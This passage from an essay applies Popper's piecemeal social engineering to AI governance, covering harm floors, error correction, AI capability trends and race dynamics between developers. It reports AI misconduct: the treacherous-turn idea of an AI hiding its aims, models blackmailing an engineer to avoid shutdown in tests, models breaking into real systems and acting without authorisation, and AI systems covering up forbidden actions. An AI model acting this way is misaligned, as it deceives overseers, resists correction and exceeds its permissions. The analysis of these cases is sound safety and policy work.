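A follower of Popper can reply that a cumulative loss is itself an evil that people can name, measure and limit. Massachusetts did this for its marshes when it began to regulate the filling of coastal wetlands in 1963, as did Connecticut in 1969. Neither state needed a plan for an ideal coast, though both acted after much of the marsh was gone.

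Environmental law has since made such reasoning routine. *The Nature of Cumulative Impacts on Biotic Diversity of Wetlands Vertebrates* describes how the US National Environmental Policy Act and similar state laws called for an analysis of cumulative impacts before individual projects went ahead. It argues that the analysis has to cover a whole landscape or region, because some effects appear long after the project that caused them, or elsewhere.

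An agency can study the total damage and still approve the project. The Clean Water Act sets a limit on the total. For a polluted river, a state works out how much of a pollutant the water can take while still meeting its quality standard, and divides that amount among the sources. A limit like this would also have restrained the official who let each project destroy 1 per cent of the remaining marsh. If the law had required her to preserve at least 90 per cent of the original marsh, she could have approved ten such projects but not an eleventh.

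The limit sets a minimum, and people can agree on a minimum without sharing an ideal. One resident may want a nature reserve, another a harbour and a third holiday homes, but all three may still accept that the coast should keep most of its marsh. Moon and Boudreaux propose something similar for AI. In areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure, they want governments to consider minimum requirements for including people in the groups with the power to decide.

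Somebody still has to choose what to measure and what minimum to set. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and that judging this involves deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Most people would probably let software calculate their taxes but not decide who goes to prison. These are value judgements, but a parliament can make them one at a time without describing a perfect society.

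Popper's test of democracy was whether people could remove their government without bloodshed, and a minimum safeguard could apply the same test to decisions people hand over to AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. A benefits office might decide every claim without AI for one week a year. If its staff could no longer manage this, the office would know it had handed over too much while it still had time to train more people.

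Floors on human participation can do harm and leave gaps. If an aligned AI makes better medical decisions than doctors, a rule that doctors must decide will cause avoidable deaths. An army that keeps people in charge of its weapons may fear one that doesn't, so some floors will need treaties. Officials can also satisfy a rule about human participation by signing whatever the computer recommends.

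A floor also protects only what people already have and have thought to measure. Kulveit and colleagues want limits on AI's influence too, but they think a positive vision is also missing, and having one would help with some losses that a floor misses. In a town that has never had a railway, each family that buys a car makes it a little less likely that anyone will build a line. The residents may end up with worse transport than they would have chosen together, without ever having had a train service whose decline they could notice.

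## Whether errors can be seen and corrected in time

Popper and Lindblom both expected reformers to learn from their mistakes. This works only if people notice an error, trace it to its cause, survive it, and correct it faster than the situation changes. The residents of a town that never had a railway, for example, can't notice that it is missing, so they won't learn from the mistake of not building one.

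### Four conditions

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons into fridges and spray cans for decades before anyone noticed that these gases were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. People can't feel ozone thinning. In 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone was falling steeply over Antarctica each spring. NASA's satellites had recorded the same fall, but the software had flagged the readings as probable errors.

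Tracing an error can be just as hard. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and the drug harmed more than 10,000 babies. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause in 1961, largely because the defect, severely shortened limbs, was otherwise extremely rare. If the drug had instead raised the overall risk of a birth defect from 3 to 3.3 per cent, a researcher would have had to compare about 53,000 women who took it with as many who didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

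An error counts as survivable here if it leaves people able to correct it, even if it kills others. In January and April 1954, two Comet airliners broke up in the air, killing all 56 people on board. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin until the metal split, which showed that repeated flights had weakened it. Engineers and airlines were still able to build safer jets.

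Finally, correction has to keep up with the harm. In March 2020, Covid infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days. Ministers knew about the epidemic and what was causing it, but infections roughly quadrupled with each week they delayed. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson later told MPs that locking down a week earlier would have cut the death toll by at least half.

### Steps that teach the wrong lesson

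In a 1979 article, *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All*, Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner argued that small steps can't replace theory, because some policies have thresholds and others have delayed effects. A city that adds one bus a day to a route may attract no new passengers, since people leave their cars at home only when buses come often enough that they don't need a timetable. An official who judges the policy by the first few buses will wrongly conclude that adding buses doesn't work.

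When harm takes years to appear, reformers can repeat a mistake many times before they see its effects. Suppose a ministry raises the legal limit for a pesticide by 10% every year, and the harm takes ten years to appear. By the time anyone falls ill from the first rise, the limit is 2.6 times what it was, and the later rises will cause more harm even if the ministry reverses them. The ministry followed Lindblom's advice at every step. It could have avoided the mistake only by knowing roughly how long to wait between rises.

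Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called most public policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). Every attempt to solve such a problem counts, because its effects are hard to undo. A chess player who loses can start another game, but a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Children who go through an experimental curriculum carry the results into adult life.

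They also doubted that governments could trace effects to causes. If a city hires more police officers and crime still rises, supporters can say that crime would have risen more without the extra officers. And small improvements can get in the way of larger ones. An office that computerises its paperwork saves money, but reorganising the work then becomes more expensive.

Rittel and Webber overstate how final most policies are. They count changing a tax rate as a wicked problem, but a parliament can reverse the change in its next budget, even if some effects remain. San Francisco eventually demolished one of its freeways, the Embarcadero, but only after an earthquake damaged it in 1989, thirty years after it opened. How easily and how fully people can undo a step depends only loosely on its size.

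Popper's best reply to all these critics is that a large plan meets the four conditions even less well. Its effects are harder to trace, and if it goes wrong, it harms more people and takes longer to undo. He wrote in *The Open Society* that when blueprints for single institutions go wrong, "the damage is not very great". Rittel and Webber partly support him, since they thought a planning system that could forecast, monitor and correct everything was unattainable and perhaps not even desirable. The psychologist Karl Weick argues in *Small Wins* that people who think of a social problem on a massive scale become too overwhelmed to tackle it inventively.

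Popper's reply is a good one to someone who wants to rebuild society, but it is less helpful when the situation is changing quickly whatever the government does. The British lockdown was a large step that affected everybody at once, but ministers could see within weeks whether infections were falling, and they could lift it. A series of small restrictions, each followed by a month of observation, would have been much worse. The reply also gives little guidance about a small step that nobody could undo, because the alternative may be not to take it.

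### A failure that might be final

In a 2002 article on human extinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that trial and error can't work for such risks, because "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." In *Superintelligence* (2014), he added that an AI might have a reason to hide its faults. If its aims conflicted with those of its developers, it would do best to cooperate while it was weak and pursue its own aims only when nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what a stronger system would do.

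Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares build on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers can run as many tests as they like on systems too weak to take over, but they can't find out how a system behaves once it is strong enough until a failure could already be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch. Gradual progress doesn't remove the difficulty, since some system will still be the first that could take over.

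The usual reply is that smaller failures come first and teach developers how to prevent the large one. Suppose a company builds ten generations of AI, and only the tenth could do irreparable harm. The first has a 50 per cent chance of failing seriously. If the company halves that chance with each new generation, it will be about 0.1 per cent by the tenth. But if nothing the company learned applies to the tenth, the chance is still 50 per cent. Both sides can accept that smaller failures will happen and that developers will eventually build a system whose failure could not be undone. They mainly disagree about how much of what developers learn from earlier systems will apply to that one.

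There have been smaller failures. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during security tests, after a mistake in another company's test environment let them reach the internet. Days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test. By the end of August Anthropic had changed some of its practices, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes, and was planning an independent review.

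So people noticed these failures and began correcting them within weeks, which supports the reply. But Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in its reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if methods that work on today's models might fail on stronger ones.

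### Whether fixing known failures prevents unknown ones

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how far such fixes carry over to new situations. Anthropic had found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did appalling things, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in many of the experiments, misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

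Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation similar to those in the tests and resisted it, but the rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when they instead used a new set of examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of this kind. However, they found that training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations.

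Another set of quite different training examples showed a person facing an ethical dilemma and the AI giving thoughtful advice. Training on these did as well on the original tests and better in an audit, with about a twenty-eighth as much material. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories weren't about blackmail.

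A narrow fix can be worse than none. A model trained on cases like those in a test will pass the test, so developers lose a warning sign while most of the fault remains. Kutasov and colleagues judged such training risky for this reason. They also note that their audits cover a limited set of situations, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

The evidence is more hopeful for failures that researchers already understand. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to counter ten of them, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours for the task. A fix can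 therefore carry over to new situations, but somebody first has to describe the failure well enough to measure it.

Failures may be getting harder to describe. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a more cautious judgement than Kutasov and colleagues reached seven months earlier. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and that AI systems have tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, researchers have to reconstruct what the model did and why from its internal activity.

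British drug law gives some support to the idea that governments, too, should teach principles instead of banning one abuse at a time. In April 2010 the government banned mephedrone, a stimulant. Sellers switched to a related chemical, which the government banned three months later, and then to other substances. In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost any mind-altering substance, including those not yet invented, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine.

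But Parliament didn't need a picture of an ideal society to write it, and explaining why blackmail is wrong isn't a blueprint either. Models are also a poor comparison for citizens, because developers choose what a model learns from and can train it again if they dislike the result. A government that treated its citizens this way would be moulding people to fit a design, which is what Popper feared from utopian planners. The experiments offer reformers at most a modest reason to explain why a rule exists, so that officials and courts can apply the rule to the next case.

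### How fast correction has to be

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of tasks models can complete. It times skilled people on the same tasks, most of them in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

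Laws usually take much longer. The British government proposed rules on online harms in April 2019, but the Online Safety Act didn't become law until October 2023, and its first main duties became enforceable only in March 2025. ChatGPT came out between the proposal and the Act. Even the EU's ban on nudification apps took eight or nine months from the Council's proposal to taking effect, long enough for METR's measure to grow about fivefold.

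Task length is a rough guide to how much is changing, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

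Real work also seems to lag well behind the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI's staff actually use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long. If both were doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind, which would give legislators useful time. Naam thinks the gap is widening. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is rarely possible for political questions.

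Outsiders can't always check how fast AI is advancing inside the companies. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A parliament that wanted to act on the finding would largely have to trust METR's account.

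Computer security is a more direct test of whether people can keep up. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first broke into AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network in April 2026. AISI spent five months building a much harder network with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last "a lot longer".

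AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that any customer could do this to a real company. But it is a good example of a threshold, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, while its successors succeeded in every run they completed. Anyone tracking only whether models could break in would have had no warning.

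Errors were corrected in time in October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported. According to TechTarget's postmortem, word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks.

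All four conditions held in this case. Friendly researchers noticed the flaws first and could point to the faulty code. Websites could survive a few days of limited access, and the maintainers could send the same fix to everyone at once. AI sped up both the threat and the correction, although the faster correction depends on defenders having models as good as the attackers'.

A law is harder to write than a software patch because people disagree about what the law should do, while nearly everyone wants a website to be secure. Parliaments can still act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction, and most of the temporary powers it created were due to expire after two years. A parliament could prepare similar powers for AI, such as the power to suspend a model for a month while experts investigate. Ministers could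 then act within days, but they would need to learn of the danger from companies that may prefer not to disclose the details.

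## Whether shared evils or shared ideals bring people together

A parliament can prepare emergency powers over AI only if enough of its members agree on what the emergency would be. Popper thought people agree more readily on evils than on ideals, and the eradication of smallpox is one of the best examples in his favour. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite ideas of a good society, but in 1966, during the Cold War, both supported a World Health Organization plan for it. The Soviet Union gave vaccine, the United States gave money and experts, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

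The rival view is that fighting evils doesn't inspire people enough. Leão (2015), in *Into the Practical Application of Piecemeal Social Engineering*, calls this the "motivation problem" and thinks a blueprint is most alluring in times of great social struggle. *The Future as a Democratic Resource* (2025) defends visions of the future in democratic politics, arguing that they help people form a group that can act and keep them committed when things go badly.

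But agreement does not always lead to effort or joint action. People can agree that something is an evil and do nothing about it, or want the same thing but hold back because they doubt others will do their part.

### Agreement about AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The signatories were a strange mixture. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories and calls them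 the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

These people could sign together because signing required little agreement. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction, without ranking them. Someone who fears for American workers and someone who fears a war can therefore support the same ban, much as Lindblom's committee members could agree on a sales tax for incompatible reasons.

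People sign an open letter only if they agree with it, so polls are better evidence of what the public thinks. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent, including majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent), thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

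This is roughly what Popper would have predicted, since more people want the government to prevent harm than to pursue most kinds of gain. But most respondents also gave high importance to economic growth, and the parties disagreed more about environmental harm, an evil, than about innovation, a good. Respondents could also call every aim important without having to choose between them. In a 2025 Gallup poll that did include a trade-off, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, though the question didn't specify how much more slowly.

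Specialists have disagreed about AI's evils much more sharply. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues with whom she had written an earlier paper on language models replied that the letter distracted people from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next month an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI posed risks today.

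This quarrel is partly about facts, since anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely has good reason to work on something else. It is also partly about whether attention to existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, which researchers can test. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. So the public seems able to worry about both. Researchers have more reason to argue about which problem comes first, because they compete for the same grants and for ministers' time.

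Popper's claim therefore holds up fairly well for recognising evils and less well for ranking them. He expected agreement because sufferers can describe what is wrong. Someone whose face appears in a fake nude picture can do that, but nobody can describe extinction from experience. Yet the letter that brought Bannon and Rice together was mainly about dangers nobody has experienced.

### Hope, fear and effort

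In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) tested whether imagining an ideal society makes people more willing to change their own. In one experiment with 201 Americans, some participants spent a few minutes writing about their ideal society, while a control group went straight to the questions. Those who had written were more willing to volunteer, donate or otherwise work for change, averaging 4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 in the control group. They were also less satisfied with their current society.

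The difference in willingness was about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34), which is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had imagined a utopia would be more willing about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

In another experiment, with 197 people, participants who started by describing their ideal society became more willing to act, whether or not they then described the present one. Those who described the present society first and then the ideal were no more willing than people who had described no ideal. Many political speeches also start with the problem and end with the promise.

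The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen had found something close to the opposite for personal goals. In one experiment in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011), 164 women students imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half went on imagining how good they looked, while the others asked themselves whether it would really be so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when the body prepares for effort, fell by about 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The condition explained 2.4 per cent of the variation (a d of about 0.3), which is roughly as small as the effect on willingness to change society.

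The other experiments had similar results. Students who pictured winning a $200 essay prize felt less energetic than students who had negative fantasies about it, and positive fantasies reduced energy more when the need was more pressing. In earlier studies, people with more positive fantasies also put in less effort, for example by sending fewer job applications.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A student who pictures everyone admiring her enjoys her success in advance and may feel there is nothing left to do. Fernando and colleagues suggest that people who imagine an ideal society automatically compare it with their own and notice how much is missing. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) agree that positive fantasies can be useful if people use them to regulate their behavior. The usual technique is to picture the goal and then the obstacle, which tends to increase effort when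 people expect to succeed. Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) also distinguish fantasies from positive expectations based on past performance, which aren't linked to low effort in the same way.

The two experiments also measured different things, stated willingness to volunteer and blood pressure. People can easily say they would volunteer without doing it, and a small drop in blood pressure over a few minutes may not matter by the next day. Neither experiment followed people long enough to see whether they joined anything.

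Later studies of utopian thinking have had mixed results. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked 413 Americans about collective action on climate change. Those who had imagined a world that had dealt with the problem were more willing to act than a control group, by 4.01 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. In a second study of 440 people, with predictions registered in advance, imagining a utopia had no overall effect. It made people more hopeful and less afraid. People who felt more hope or more fear were more willing to act, and the link was stronger for fear, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

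| What people did first (second study) | Average willingness to act, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Imagined a future that had dealt with climate change | 3.62 |
| Imagined a future that had not | 3.96 |
| Thought about the climate as it is now | 3.93 |
| Nothing | 3.35 |

People who had thought about the present climate were about as willing to act as those who had imagined a catastrophe. They were slightly more willing than those who had imagined a utopia, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The first result gives some support to Popper, who wanted reformers to start from existing evils.

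Bosone, Thiriot and colleagues got a more favourable result in *Visioning Sustainable Futures* (2024) by giving people a ready-made vision. In their experiment with 300 people, reading about a low-carbon society in 2050 increased participants' intention to act, whether that society relied on frugal living or green technology.

The content of the vision seems to matter too. *Greens or space invaders*, by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, compared a green utopia, with clean energy and just enough for everyone, with a high-tech one in which robots satisfy almost every desire. Among 124 people, those who liked the green utopia more also wanted more to change society and were more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech utopia wasn't clearly linked to either. In a second study, with 288 people, participants thought ordinary citizens could do more to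 bring about the green utopia than the high-tech one. The green utopia also made them more willing to act for the environment, though that measure obviously favors a green utopia.

AI developers' visions of abundance resemble the high-tech utopia. If these results also apply to AI, people may like the idea of cheap energy and personal AGI but see nothing for themselves to do except wait. The technological vision in the study by Bosone and colleagues may have worked better because it gave citizens something to do, such as heating their homes with heat pumps.

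In *Collective futures*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013) studied which features of an imagined future go with support for it today. In eight studies, 595 people imagined society in 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or more power for a particular religious group. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently linked to supporting the change now. Expectations about crime, education or technology weren't. The link doesn't show that a kinder vision wins converts, because someone who already wants legal marijuana will probably imagine pleasant effects.

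### Two games

People who want to act together can still fail to do so. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. They could have met just as well elsewhere, but each expected the other to think of the station. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. A widely known vision of a good future might work the same way by helping rivals predict what the others will do.

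Suppose two AI developers can each either race ahead or hold back until they know how to build superintelligence safely. Each number measures how good a result is for a developer, and the two games differ only in what a developer gets by racing while the other holds back.

| | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Race alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 each | 2 each | 0 | 3 |
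| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 each | 2 each | 0 | 5 |

In the stag hunt, a developer does best by copying its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can each last. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Holding back is therefore better on average when a developer thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than two in three. A vision that both have publicly endorsed might raise each one's estimate of that chance from 50 to 80 per cent, and both would then hold back even though the payoffs had not changed.

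In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Even if it is certain that the rival will hold back, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. A shared vision can't solve this problem, but a penalty can. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 2 for racing alone, the payoff for doing so would fall back to 3, and the developers would be in a stag hunt again.

Repetition can also help developers hold back. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Racing first gains a developer 1 in that round but loses it 2 in each later round, so it brings no net gain on average if there is always at least a one in three chance of another round. But if a superintelligence gave its owner lasting dominance, there would be no later rounds to deter racing.

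Which game AI developers are playing depends partly on how confident they are in their own safety work. Suppose winning the race is worth 6 to a developer that keeps control of its superintelligence and nothing to one that loses control. A developer that thinks it has an even chance of keeping control values racing alone at 3 and is in a stag hunt. One that puts the chance at five in six values racing alone at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The switch between the two games comes at a chance of two in three. Persuading developers that they could lose control makes racing less attractive even to those that expect to win, which a positive vision may not be able to do.

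Public statements seldom show which game the players think they are in. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that President Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage. These positions fit either game, because in both everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint race, and whoever holds back alone does worst. We would learn more from knowing whether the American government would still race if it could be sure that China had stopped. If either side would race even when the other had stopped, the other has to race too, however attractive their common vision is.

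According to its preamble, the *Statement on Superintelligence* is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. That makes sense in a stag hunt, where each developer needs to know that the others want to hold back and that they know it wants to as well. However, most of the signatories don't decide what AI companies build.

### Attempts to supply a vision

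Several organisations have tried to produce positive visions of AI. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes. Teams had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years, and to supply a timeline and short stories about everyday life. They had to assume that there had been no major wars and that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power. They could explain how the rivals had managed this, but they couldn't conclude that it was unlikely.

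The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, runs a programme called Existential Hope, named after a 2015 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who wanted a term for the chance that the future turns out extremely well. The programme publishes interviews, teaches worldbuilding and has developed scenarios for 2035. In one, developers build AI as controllable tools instead of independent agents, and in another, many separate groups develop defensive technologies. More recent efforts include MacAskill's work on viatopia and the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The Future of Life Institute presents the declaration as a choice between replacing people and using trustworthy AI to amplify what they can do.

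There is hardly any evidence that these projects have changed a company's or government's decisions. Organisers can count entries and readers, but a minister may read and enjoy a story about 2045 without changing any policy.

There is better evidence that an older exercise in South Africa influenced policy. In 1991 and 1992, 22 people from rival political and business groups met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, and wrote four stories about the country's next ten years. In one of them, called Icarus, a popular new government spends far too much and the economy collapses. Trevor Manuel, who took part, later became finance minister and kept spending tight. He credited Mont Fleur with some influence, but investors were pressing the government in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much the exercise mattered. The story people usually mention is the warning, although the group also wrote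 a hopeful one.

A campaign can also lose supporters by promoting a vision. *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* reports that people who view a sustainable world positively are more likely to act after imagining one. Those who dislike the vision may withdraw. Suppose 70 of 100 legislators would vote to restrict superintelligence, and the sponsors add a preamble about the society AI should serve. If 25 of the 70 can't accept the preamble, the bill is left with 45 votes and loses its majority, even if 30 of the remaining supporters love the addition. For a movement that needs volunteers rather than votes, the added enthusiasm may be worth the lost support.

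Sponsors can reduce the risk by keeping the vision vague. The Pro-Human AI Declaration refers to dignity, liberty and stronger communities, which few people will object to. But a religious conservative and a socialist may want very different kinds of community, and the text doesn't help them choose between a law that would strengthen one kind and a law that would strengthen the other. A more precise vision would guide them better, but it would probably lose the support of one of them.

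Leaving ideals out may only postpone the disagreement. The Allies of the Second World War agreed that they had to defeat Hitler, but afterwards they couldn't agree on what kind of country Germany should become, and it stayed divided for four decades. The signatories of the superintelligence statement may face a similar problem. Even if scientists ever agree that superintelligence can be built safely, the ban would stay in place until there was strong public support for ending it, and voters can hardly give that support without some idea of what the superintelligence would be for.
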